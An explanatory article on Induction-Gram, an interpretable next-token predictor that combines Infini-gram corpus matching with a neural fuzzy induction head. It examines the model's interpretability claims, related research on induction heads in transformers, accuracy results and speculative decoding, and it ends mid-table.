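# Induction-Gram: an interpretable language model built from n-grams and a hand-made induction head

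## What Induction-Gram is and how it predicts the next token

Induction-Gram is a language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It searches for earlier passages that resemble the end of the current text, counts what followed them, and turns the counts into probabilities. It was designed so that a person can check each prediction by reading the passages it is based on.

N-gram models, an old family of language models that count word sequences in stored text, allow this kind of check but predict poorly. Large language models predict much better, but they compute each prediction using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from those numbers. In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) tried to close some of the gap by improving an n-gram model. They started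 with Infini-gram, which scales to trillions of words, and added a hand-made version of the induction head, a mechanism that researchers had found inside large language models. The combination beat earlier interpretable models by up to 26 percentage points at predicting the next word or word piece, and the team also adapted the method to predict brain recordings.

Six researchers at Microsoft Research, Seoul National University and Stanford University posted that preprint at the end of October 2024. Eunji Kim and Sriya Mantena are equal first authors, Sungroh Yoon and Jianfeng Gao are the corresponding authors, and Weiwei Yang and Chandan Singh are co-authors. A revised version appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, under the new title *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025). It emphasizes a module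 called the Generalized Induction-Head Model, or GIM, which searches only the text the model has been given. Induction-Gram is the name of the full 2024 system, which also searches a large stored corpus.

### Counting n-grams

Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program that cuts text into tokens, called the tokenizer, differs from model to model. Kim and colleagues ran everything twice, once with the tokenizer from GPT-2 and once with the one from LLaMA-2, two older large language models.

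An n-gram is a run of n tokens. To predict what follows "natural language", an n-gram model counts how often that phrase occurs in its stored text and how often each token comes next. According to Infini-gram's *Python Package* documentation, "natural language" occurs 257 times in the validation part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text, and "processing" follows it 76 times. The model therefore gives "processing" a probability of 76/257, or about 30%.

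Choosing n is difficult. A 5-gram model uses only the last four tokens. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) found in *Infini-gram* that such a model predicted only 29% of tokens correctly on human-written text, even with counts from hundreds of billions of tokens. If n is 16, most 15-token contexts never occur in the corpus, so the count in the denominator is zero and the model can't make a prediction. A larger n also requires more storage. The table of counts grows almost exponentially with n, and a table of all 5-grams in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would already take up 28 terabytes.

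Infini-gram does without the table and without a fixed n. In place of the table it uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the string "aabaca". Counting positions from zero, the sorted list looks like this:

| Row | Starting position | Text from there to the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
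| 1 | 5 | a |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca |
| 3 | 1 | abaca |
| 4 | 3 | aca |
| 5 | 2 | baca |
| 6 | 4 | ca |

Sorting puts texts with the same beginning next to each other, so all four occurrences of "a" are in rows 1 to 4. A program can find that block by binary search. It compares the target with the middle row, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats until it finds the first and last matching rows. The number of rows in the block is the count of "a". The letter after "a" in each row is a continuation. Here "a", "b" and "c" each follow once, and the remaining "a" ends the string.

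Each comparison halves what is left to search, so search time grows slowly with the size of the corpus. Finding one end of a block in 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons. The array stores only the starting positions of the texts, which takes five bytes per token, and the token itself takes another two. Liu and colleagues built the index for the 1.4-trillion-token corpus in about two days, and could then count an n-gram of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

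### The longest match

With counting this cheap, Infini-gram can pick a different n for every prediction. It takes the longest run of tokens at the end of the input that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and counts what followed that run. If *s* is that longest matching run, the probability of token *w* after input *x* is

$$P_\infty(w \mid x) = \frac{\text{count}(s\,w)}{\text{count}(s)}$$

Suppose the input is "I love natural language" and the corpus is again the Pile's validation text. The corpus contains neither the full phrase nor "love natural language". It does contain "natural language", so Infini-gram falls back to those two tokens and gives "processing" a probability of 30%.

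The effective n is the length of the match, which is 2 here. This definition comes from Kim and colleagues, and the figures below use it unless marked otherwise. Liu and colleagues also count the predicted token, so they would call it 3. Predictions are more accurate when the match is longer. In Liu and colleagues' test, Infini-gram got 47% of tokens right overall, and more than 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long.

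Researchers have since used the search engine more to study training data than as a language model. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes OLMoTrace, a system built on the search engine that shows which parts of a language model's output appear word for word in its training text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the suffix array with a compressed index, which needs 7% of the original's storage according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) uses a graphics processor to build the index 3.0 to 8.2 times as quickly.

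The main limitation of a suffix array is that it finds only word-for-word matches, and two 2026 projects try to relax this. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds while allowing substituted, inserted and missing words. Its exact lookup is also about 33 times faster than Infini-gram's. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) expands the keywords of a query before searching. Kim and colleagues had tried to address the same limitation in 2024, but they allowed inexact matches only within the input and kept the corpus search exact.

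### When the corpus does not resemble the input

The researchers began with an experiment on BabyLM, a small collection that includes film subtitles, transcribed conversation, old books and simple encyclopedia articles. They built several versions of Infini-gram, each with a different reference corpus (the stored text it searches), and had each version predict BabyLM test text.

The version built on BabyLM's own development text, which has about 19 million tokens, did best. The version built on the Pile's training set came second, even though that corpus has 383 billion tokens, roughly 20,000 times as many. The version built on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages with about 10 billion tokens, did far worse than either. OpenWebText also produced fewer long matches than the BabyLM text did, while the Pile recovered some long matches because of its size.

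So a corpus is more useful the more it resembles the text being predicted, and adding more text is an inefficient way to make up for a poor match. The input context, which is the text the model has received so far, is therefore an attractive place to search. It is tiny, at most 1,024 tokens in these tests, but it shares its author, subject and names with the text being predicted.

Large language models already exploit this. They run on a network design called the transformer, whose attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a type of head that completes repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and later A comes up again, the head finds the earlier A, attends to the B after it, and raises the probability that B comes next:

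A B … A → B

Once a story has mentioned a Captain Ferrand, for example, "Ferrand" becomes a likely next word when "Captain" appears again, even if the name was nowhere in the training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues call an attention head that does this an induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that ordinary attention heads learn this behaviour during standard training, without anyone designing it into the transformer.

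Kim and colleagues built their induction head by hand. Its simplest version applies Infini-gram's longest-match rule to the input context instead of the corpus.

### Three ways to predict

Induction-Gram therefore has three predictors. Exact matching in the reference corpus is plain Infini-gram. Exact matching in the input context applies the same rule to the text so far. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the input that also appears earlier, and counts which tokens came next. In one of the preprint's examples, the input is a series of short articles on French villages. It ends "Breuschwickersheim is a commune. It is in Grand Est in the", and three earlier articles use the same wording about other villages. The match is 12 tokens long and "Bas" follows it all three times, so the model predicts "Bas".

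Few texts repeat themselves so neatly. One typo or one changed verb ending is enough to cut an exact match short, and within 1,024 tokens most matches are short to begin with. Fuzzy matching in the input context deals with this by comparing whole windows of text and accepting partial resemblance. It works as follows:

1. Take the last *k* tokens of the input as the query. Kim and colleagues set *k* to 32 with the GPT-2 tokenizer and 64 with LLaMA-2's.
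2. Slide a window of the same length over the earlier text, and give each window a similarity score between 0 and 1 against the query.
3. Add each window's score to the count of the token that came right after that window.
4. Divide each token's count by the total, so that the results sum to 1.

In symbols, if *q* is the query, *u* an earlier window and *s(u, q)* the similarity score,

$$c(w) = \sum_{u \text{ followed by } w} s(u, q), \qquad P_{\text{fuzzy}}(w) = \frac{c(w)}{\sum_{v} c(v)}$$

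where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. A window identical to the query scores 1 and adds exactly one to the count, as in any n-gram model. A window that resembles the query less closely adds a fraction.

The scores come from a small transformer, the Fuzzy Matching Model, which Kim and colleagues trained to rate two passages as similar when a large language model would predict similar next tokens after both. It can therefore match passages that share few words. For example, when a football commentary ends with "now it comes", the best match is an earlier passage ending in "the cross coming", so Induction-Gram predicts "in", the word that followed the earlier passage.

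That best match scores only 0.160, and the next four score between 0.072 and 0.083. Low scores like these matter because every earlier window adds to the sum, and a full context has nearly a thousand windows. A common word can therefore get the highest count without any close match. For example, forty windows that each score 0.02 and come before "the" would add 0.8 to the count for "the", more than a single good match scoring 0.7 would add to the count for another token.

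### Choosing a predictor

For each token, Induction-Gram uses one of the three predictors and ignores the other two. The preprint's overview diagram has a box marked "Merge", but the formula contains no averaging. It compares the effective n in the corpus with the effective n in the context, and both with a threshold:

- If the corpus match is longer than the context match and longer than the threshold, use the corpus counts.
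- If the context match is at least as long as the corpus match and longer than the threshold, use the exact context counts.
- Otherwise, use fuzzy matching.

When two matches are equally long, Induction-Gram uses the one from the context. This fits the BabyLM result, as a match from the same document probably predicts the next token better.

The threshold is 8 tokens with the GPT-2 tokenizer and 9 with LLaMA-2's. Kim and colleagues chose these values by cross-validation on BabyLM's training text, which has about 100 million tokens. They left out one of its six parts because it was too small, then tested on each of the remaining five in turn, using the other four as the reference corpus. They set the threshold at these values because Infini-gram did better than exact context matching once its effective n passed them.

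This is a slightly odd way to set the threshold. The cited comparison is between the two exact predictors, but the threshold mainly determines when fuzzy matching takes over. The corpora in the cross-validation were also thousands of times smaller than the Pile. A seven-token match could occur hundreds of times in the Pile's training set, which would give a fairly solid estimate, but the rule would still discard it. With the Pile, the full model does slightly worse than Infini-gram alone on one of the test sets, and the threshold may be part of the reason.

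The threshold also means that Induction-Gram uses the corpus less often than one might expect. Liu and colleagues measured match lengths on the Pile's validation text, using the LLaMA-2 tokenizer and a corpus of 360 billion tokens from the Pile's training set. The median effective n was 7, meaning a match of six tokens. Induction-Gram would need a match of at least ten tokens to use the corpus, so even under these favourable conditions the corpus would supply fewer than half of the predictions. Long matches in the context are also rare, and fuzzy matching probably supplies most of the remaining predictions.

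### A worked example

Kim and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with a researcher deciding where to send a paper. The researcher has submitted to the "international conference on learning representations", mentions "another international conference on deep learning", and then writes "I chose international conference on". The model has to predict the next word.

Both exact predictors find the phrase "international conference on". It occurs 30 times in the corpus, followed by "information" 18 times, "learning" 10 times and "machine" twice. It occurs twice earlier in the context, followed once by "learning" and once by "deep", so exact context matching produces a tie between those two words.

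Neither result counts, because the matches are only about three tokens long, well short of the threshold. The rule passes to fuzzy matching. The preprint's illustration shows four earlier windows with their scores:

| End of the earlier window | Next token | Score | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| my paper to international | conference | 0.11 | 5% |
| paper to international conference | on | 0.25 | 12% |
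| to international conference on | learning | 0.98 | 47% |
| another international conference on | deep | 0.76 | 36% |

If these four windows were the whole context, the scores would sum to 2.10, and "learning" would win with 0.98/2.10, or 47%, against 36% for "deep". In a real run, both shares would be smaller because the many windows left out of this illustration would add to the total. The other 17% goes to "conference" and "on". Neither word makes sense after "international conference on", but weak matches also count, and each word followed a window that slightly resembles the query.

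Fuzzy matching breaks the tie because its windows include the words before the repeated phrase. "To international conference on" is closer to the query than "another international conference on", and the difference of 0.22 in their scores determines the prediction.

Infini-gram alone would have predicted "information", with a probability of 60%, because that word most often follows the phrase in other people's writing. The guess is sensible for conferences in general, but this researcher has not mentioned a conference with that word in its name.

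## How far the model can be inspected, and how it compares with induction heads in transformers

The result in the conference example depended on a gap of 0.22 between two similarity scores. A neural network produces the scores used in fuzzy matching, which probably supplies most of Induction-Gram's predictions. How far a person can inspect the model therefore depends largely on this network.

### The similarity score

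Kim and colleagues count two passages as similar if the same tokens are likely to follow both. "She poured herself a cup of" and "they ordered another pot of" share only one word, but "tea" is a good guess after either, so the pair should get a high similarity score.

To put a number on this, suppose a large language model reads both passages. Call its next-token probabilities *P* after one passage and *Q* after the other, and let *M* be the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far *P* and *Q* are from that average:

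$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\ln\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The similarity is then

$$s = e^{-\text{JSD}(P, Q)}$$

Identical predictions have a divergence of 0 and a similarity of 1. With a toy vocabulary of two words, if the predicted probabilities are 90% and 10% for one passage and 70% and 30% for the other, the divergence is 0.03 and the similarity 0.97. If the second passage's probabilities are instead 10% and 90%, the divergence rises to 0.37 and the similarity falls to 0.69.

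Running a large language model over every window would be slow. It would also defeat the purpose, since that model could simply predict the next token itself. The Fuzzy Matching Model is a cheaper substitute. It turns each window into a vector, a long list of numbers, and compares two windows by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is

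$$s \approx e^{-(1-\cos)/0.1}$$

Dividing by 0.1 makes the score drop steeply:

| Cosine | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 |

It would take about 150 windows with a cosine of 0.5 to equal one exact match.

Taken literally, the two formulas can't give the same values. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so the similarity as defined never falls below 0.5. The network's scores go far lower, and the best match in the football example scored only 0.160. At most, the network can reproduce the order in which the definition ranks passages. The lower scores are probably better for prediction. If each of a thousand windows added at least 0.5 to the count, together they would add at least 500, while a perfect match would add only 1. Fuzzy matching would then predict little more than the most common word in the context.

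### Training and size

The Fuzzy Matching Model has three or four transformer layers, depending on the version. Kim and colleagues trained it on text from OpenWebText or the Pile, using LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion learned parameters, as the teacher. The training objective combines cross-entropy, which mainly penalizes the network for giving too little weight where the teacher gives a lot, with reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which mainly penalizes it for giving weight where the teacher gives almost none.

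Only part of this induction head is hand-made. People wrote the rule for counting and copying, but the measure of how similar two passages are comes from a large language model.

Nor is the network especially small. The LLaMA-2 version takes over the embedding width of LLaMA2-7B, meaning the length of the vector that represents each token. That model has 32 attention heads per layer and 128 dimensions per head, according to the model list of Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which makes the width 4,096. A standard transformer layer has about 12 times the square of its width in parameters. With three layers and an embedding table for LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, the total is

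$$3 \times 12 \times 4{,}096^2 + 32{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 604 \text{ million} + 131 \text{ million} \approx 0.7 \text{ billion}$$

This estimate assumes standard layer shapes, so an unusual layer design would change it. If it is roughly right, the interpretable model contains a neural network about as large as GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

### What a reader can check

Kim and colleagues claim "complete interpretability during inference", which is the stage when a finished model makes predictions. The claim holds for exact matching. In the example about French villages, a reader can find the three matching passages and redo the calculation by hand.

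Fuzzy matching is harder to defend as interpretable. In the football example, a reader can see the passage ending in "the cross coming", its score and the word that followed it, but not why the network gave that passage 0.160. Working backwards through the formula gives a cosine of about 0.82 for that passage and 0.74 or 0.75 for the next four. These cosines compare long vectors whose individual numbers have no known meaning. The most natural guess is that the network matched the two passages because both describe a cross arriving, but it may have picked up on something else, such as the rhythm of live commentary, and the display wouldn't show which.

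A short list of top matches can also leave out most of the evidence, because weak matches add up. The five best scores in the football example total less than 0.5. If the other windows in a full context averaged 0.001 each, their total would be about twice that of the top five. Anyone can print the complete list, but few people would read a thousand overlapping windows to check one token.

The best argument for calling the model interpretable is that every prediction is still a weighted vote of passages that anyone can read. The votes are added together, so the exact effect of removing one passage's vote can be worked out by arithmetic, which is not true inside a large language model. A reader who sees that a prediction came from an irrelevant passage can discount the prediction without knowing why the network chose that passage. This could be most of what a user needs in high-stakes domains,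 which the 2025 abstract gives as the motivation.

It doesn't extend to questions about individual words, though. Each token of the context belongs to up to 32 or 64 windows, depending on the version, so changing one word can shift dozens of scores, and only the network determines by how much. "Complete" is therefore too strong, because a reader can fully trace Induction-Gram's predictions to their sources but can only partly explain why those sources were selected.

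### Evidence that transformers do something similar

Kim and colleagues also present the design as reverse-engineering part of a large language model. The mathematics gives this some support. When fuzzy matching divides each count by the total, a constant factor cancels, and what remains is

$$P_{\text{fuzzy}}(w) = \frac{\sum_{u \text{ followed by } w} e^{10\cos(u, q)}}{\sum_{u} e^{10\cos(u, q)}}$$

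where *q* is the query and *u* an earlier window, as before. Attention heads weight earlier positions by the same kind of formula, known as softmax. Fuzzy matching is in effect a single attention head that compares whole windows and copies the token after each one. Whether ordinary transformers learn to do this is an empirical question.

Some evidence predates the preprint. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings from randomly generated artificial languages, so a model had to infer each new language from the examples in its context. In one eight-layer transformer, heads in layers 2 and 3 each passed along information about the previous token. A head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens, which makes it an "n-gram head", an induction head that matches more than one token.

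The predictions also looked like those of n-gram counting. Akyürek and colleagues compared them by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A large transformer's predictions were 0.21 from a 3-gram model's and 0.36 from the true distribution of the language. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that learned how to combine the counts for contexts of different lengths.

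They then built exact-match n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters and trained them on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. In a transformer, the extra heads cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 16.96 to 15.82, or 6.7%. This suggests that hand-built matching is useful on real language and that a transformer of this size doesn't fully learn it on its own.

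The closest parallel to fuzzy matching is a later result in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Markov chains, artificial sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last *k* symbols. It proved by construction that a two-layer transformer can compare the last *k* symbols with every earlier stretch of the same length and give partial matches partial weight. The weight grows exponentially with the number of agreeing positions. For example, if *k* is 3 and each agreeing position multiplies the weight by *e*², about 7.4, a full match has a weight of 403, a stretch that agrees in two positions has a weight of 55, and a stretch that agrees in none has a weight of 1.

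This resembles Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, a classical n-gram technique that mixes estimates from long contexts, which are specific but rare, with estimates from short ones. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers, including standard ones, on such sequences and found the attention patterns their construction predicts. When the input began with a special start marker, the models used it to add a small constant to every count, so a symbol that had not yet appeared in that context still got some probability.

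Both studies support the idea that trained transformers match contexts and weight what followed each match, and the 2026 result supports graded weights in particular. But the detailed circuits come from artificial sequences, where little besides matching could help prediction. The circuit described by D'Angelo and colleagues also builds its partial matches from identical symbols, while the Fuzzy Matching Model can match passages that share hardly any words. Both studies found models that combine evidence from longer and shorter matches. Induction-Gram is cruder in this respect than the mechanism it imitates, because it switches between predictors at a fixed threshold.

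### What a hand-made induction head leaves out

Even a perfect copy of an induction head would reproduce only part of what a transformer does with its context. Three studies from 2025 give some idea of how much it would leave out.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a word's meaning instead of its tokens. Many words span several tokens, and a head that raises the probability of a word's second token before the model has produced the first is probably carrying the whole word. They found these "concept induction heads" in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the heads overlapped little with those that copy single tokens.

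They then disabled each group separately by replacing the heads' outputs with average values, and gave the models 1,024 prompts per task. Each prompt contained a list of ten words and a second list to complete, such as their English translations. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Disabling the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense strings but not tasks involving meaning. The model could still copy English words with either group disabled. With 32 token heads disabled, it began to paraphrase sentences that it should have copied, for example writing "many times" for "in many cases". Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

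In another test, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads while a model was translating the Spanish "niño" into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Induction-Gram has no counterpart to this. Fuzzy matching uses meaning to find a relevant earlier passage, but then copies the next token literally. It cannot predict a token that is absent from the input context, so it could translate a word only if the translation was already there.

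Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task such as "name the capital". To find function-vector heads, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted a head's average output from unscrambled prompts, and measured how much this restored the right answer. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on 45 tasks, and tested the effect of disabling heads on 19 of those tasks. Each test prompt contained ten worked examples and a new question.

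Disabling function-vector heads caused a large drop in accuracy. Disabling induction heads also lowered accuracy, but mostly because some of them doubled as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept those heads active, disabling the remaining induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as disabling random heads. The two kinds may still be related, since many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000.

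This matters less for Induction-Gram because it predicts ordinary text. Yin and Steinhardt also measured something closer to that task, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Copying an induction head seems reasonable for next-token prediction but poorly suited to learning new tasks from examples.

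The remaining study, *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), removed the incentive to copy during training. The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the Pile, one of them normally. The other, HAPAX, got no training signal from any token that completed a pair of tokens already present in the context, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. By the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

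Performance fell much less on tasks whose answers have to come from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Of the 21 such tasks with a statistically significant difference, HAPAX did better on 13. It named the right capital 42.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model, but on sentiment classification, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 15.8%. Part of the ordinary model's advantage came from copying labels out of the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that contained the correct answer, HAPAX did better in 20 of 21 significant comparisons.

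Some induction heads remained in HAPAX. They still attended to the token that followed an earlier match, but six of the ten strongest lowered that token's probability instead of raising it. The experiment also covers only one pair of fairly small models, but it is still good evidence that a model can learn a lot from its context without much literal copying.

The 31.7% figure also helps in judging Induction-Gram, because it is roughly the largest share of tokens in the Pile that exact copying from the context could predict correctly, even if the copier always chose correctly among several earlier continuations. Fuzzy matching can exceed this limit because it can predict any token that already occurs in the context, regardless of which tokens came before it.

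### Explaining opaque models or building transparent ones

Chandan Singh, a co-author of Induction-Gram, has also co-written papers on explaining opaque models after training and on building transparent models with a language model's help. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (2023) uses a language model to summarize the phrases that most strongly activate a component of a network, then tests the summary on newly written text. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with Large Language Models during Training* (2023) uses a large language model to help fit simple classifiers. One kind adds up a fixed weight for each word or phrase and doesn't need the language model after training.

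In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus to safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

Induction-Gram belongs mainly to the second approach, but it is less transparent than the 2023 classifiers because it runs a neural network for every fuzzy prediction, while they need one only during training. The classifiers replace their network with a readable table of phrases, but this isn't practical for Induction-Gram because there are far too many possible 32-token passages to list.

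## Tests on text: next-token accuracy and decoding speed

Kim and colleagues tested how much accuracy Induction-Gram gains from its neural matcher, which makes it harder to inspect than a plain n-gram model. They used BabyLM's test set, the validation part of the Pile, and FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They drew 100,000 random sequences with 1,024 tokens of context from both the Pile and FineWeb, but only 32,000 to 34,000 from BabyLM because its test set is small. The score is the share of tokens for which a model's top guess was right. With samples this large, chance typically moves a score by 0.3 percentage points or less, so a difference of one point is probably real.

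They did not report perplexity, the usual measure for language models. Perplexity depends on the probability *p* that a model gave to each of the *N* true tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

This becomes infinite if the model gives even one true token a probability of zero, which n-gram models often do. Smoothing, which reserves a little probability for unseen tokens, would avoid the problem, but the result would then partly depend on the smoothing method.

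Accuracy depends only on the top guess. In the conference example, fuzzy matching gave "learning" 47% and "deep" 36%, while Infini-gram gave "deep" no probability. If the researcher had written "deep", both would have scored zero. The tests therefore don't show whether the model's probabilities are reliable, which matters to anyone who wants to sample text from it or know how far to trust a guess.

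### Accuracy

These are the main results with the LLaMA-2 tokenizer, in percent. Infini-gram and Induction-Gram both use the Pile's training set (383 billion tokens) as their reference corpus.

| Model | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact matching in the context only | 37.0 | 19.6 | 32.6 |
| Fuzzy matching in the context only | 42.7 | 28.3 | 38.5 |
| Infini-gram | 33.5 | 39.3 | 49.2 |
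| Induction-Gram | 49.4 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 62.2 | 57.1 | 64.4 |

On BabyLM, Induction-Gram beats each of its parts by a wide margin and closes a little over half of the gap between Infini-gram and LLaMA2-7B. On the Pile it closes about 7% of the gap, and on FineWeb it does worse than Infini-gram alone.

The loss on FineWeb is probably due to the selection threshold, which Kim and colleagues tuned on much smaller corpora. Fuzzy matching is 11 points less accurate than corpus matching on FineWeb, so some of the shorter corpus matches that the threshold excludes must be better than the fuzzy guesses that replace them.

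Fuzzy matching beats exact matching in the context by 5.7 to 8.7 points. The advantage comes from the common cases where the longest exact match is under three tokens. Infini-gram, by contrast, is strongest on long matches. When it finds one in the Pile for BabyLM text, it is even more accurate than LLaMA2-7B, but such matches are rare.

Exact matching reaches 32.6% accuracy on the Pile, slightly above the 31.7% limit suggested by the HAPAX experiment. That limit is rough because it depends on the tokenizer and the sample of text. Fuzzy matching has a looser limit, the share of tokens that already occur in the context. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that this share is about 60% in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text similar to FineWeb, with a context of about 4,000 tokens. Fuzzy matching gets 28.3% on FineWeb with a quarter of that context, so a better matcher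 could probably improve on that considerably.

Kim and colleagues also compared Induction-Gram with GPT-2, using GPT-2's tokenizer. Scores under the two tokenizers are not comparable, because the tokenizers cut the same text into different pieces. For example, exact context matching scores 37.0% on the Pile with GPT-2's tokenizer and 32.6% with LLaMA-2's, although the rule is the same. These are the GPT-2 results, with OpenWebText as the reference corpus:

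| Model | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infini-gram | 16.7 | 25.5 | 22.7 |
| Induction-Gram | 41.8 | 27.2 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | 46.9 | 39.0 | 52.3 |

On BabyLM, the baseline is 30 points behind GPT-2 in next-token accuracy, and Induction-Gram narrows that gap to about 5 points. On FineWeb, it narrows the gap only from 13.5 points to 11.8.

### Where the 26 points come from

The preprint's headline gain of "up to 26" percentage points comes from one setting, in which the test text is the Pile and the reference corpus is BabyLM's small development text. Infini-gram scores 13.2% there and Induction-Gram scores 39.6%.

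This baseline is weak because film subtitles and transcribed conversation are poorly suited to predicting the Pile, which includes program code and scientific papers. Fuzzy matching scores 38.5% on the same text without any corpus, so nearly all of the gain comes from using the context instead of an unsuitable corpus.

The other results follow the same pattern. With OpenWebText as the corpus, adding the context raises accuracy by 23.1 points on BabyLM, which is quite unlike OpenWebText, but by only 0.8 on FineWeb, which is also web text. With BabyLM's own development text as the corpus, accuracy on BabyLM's test text rises by 4.1 points. With the Pile's training set, the largest corpus, accuracy changes by +15.9 points on BabyLM, −1.3 on FineWeb and +1.1 on the Pile. These three figures are the most useful for judging the method, because someone who wanted the most accurate n-gram model would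 start with the largest corpus.

Kim and colleagues give the gain as "up to 25" points in the abstract of the 2025 version. The small change may reflect that version's emphasis on searching the context alone, since fuzzy matching without a corpus beats the same weak baseline by 25.3 points.

### Context matching or a larger corpus

Kim and colleagues also argue that fuzzy matching is more efficient than enlarging the corpus from 10.3 billion tokens to 383 billion, which they describe as a 38-fold increase (the rounded counts give 37). We can check this claim against their results. Infini-gram with OpenWebText is the baseline, and the other rows show the effect of each change.

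| Model | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infini-gram with OpenWebText | 20.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Add context matching | 43.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Switch to the Pile's training set instead | 33.5 | 39.3 | 49.2 |

Measured by accuracy, the claim holds on BabyLM but fails on the Pile and FineWeb. The Pile comparison slightly favors the larger corpus, which comes from the same collection as the test text. On FineWeb, which doesn't have that problem, the larger corpus adds 9.8 points and context matching adds 0.8.

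The claim is more convincing for storage. At Infini-gram's seven bytes per token, the larger index takes about 2.7 terabytes, compared with roughly 70 gigabytes for the OpenWebText index. The matcher would add between one and two gigabytes if it has about 0.7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

Fuzzy matching depends on a lot of outside text, although Kim and colleagues list it as using no reference corpus. The matcher's teacher, LLaMA2-7B, was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the LLaMA-2 version of the matcher was trained on the Pile, so its training data included text similar to the Pile's test set. Exact context matching is the only method in the comparison that learned nothing from other text.

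### Short contexts and reasoning

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their induction head helps little when the context is short or uninformative. At the start of a document or after a one-line question, for example, it would have almost nothing to copy from. They suggest fetching relevant documents and adding them to the context. The accuracy tests don't measure how serious the weakness is, because they all use 1,024-token contexts.

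They also expect the model to struggle with tasks that need reasoning, because it works by matching passages. If a text gives the price of one ticket and asks for the price of seven, an earlier passage may contain a similar question, but copying its answer would usually be wrong. None of the text tests measures this directly. Many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from familiar phrasing, so a model can score 40% or 50% without being able to solve such problems.

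### Drafting text for a larger model

Context matching can also speed up a large language model through speculative decoding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, describe the method as "guess-and-verify". When the large model always picks its most likely token, it works like this:

1. A cheap model drafts the next several tokens.
2. The large model reads the whole draft in one pass and computes its own prediction at each position.
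3. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from its own choice, and puts its own token there.
4. The cheap model starts a new draft from that point.

The large model can check several tokens in parallel, so one pass over a short draft takes little longer than producing a single token. Every pass yields at least one token, even if the whole draft is wrong. A poor draft therefore slows decoding but doesn't change the text.

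Kim and colleagues used fuzzy context matching to draft tokens for three LLaMA-2 models, which continued 1,024-token prompts for up to another 1,024 tokens. They ran the tests on an A40 graphics processor and again on two faster H100s. The last two columns give the speed relative to the large model working alone.

| Large model | Hardware | Draft from | BabyLM | Pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
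| LLaMA2-7B | A40 | TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA2-7B | A40 | Fuzzy matching | 1.71 | 1.50 |
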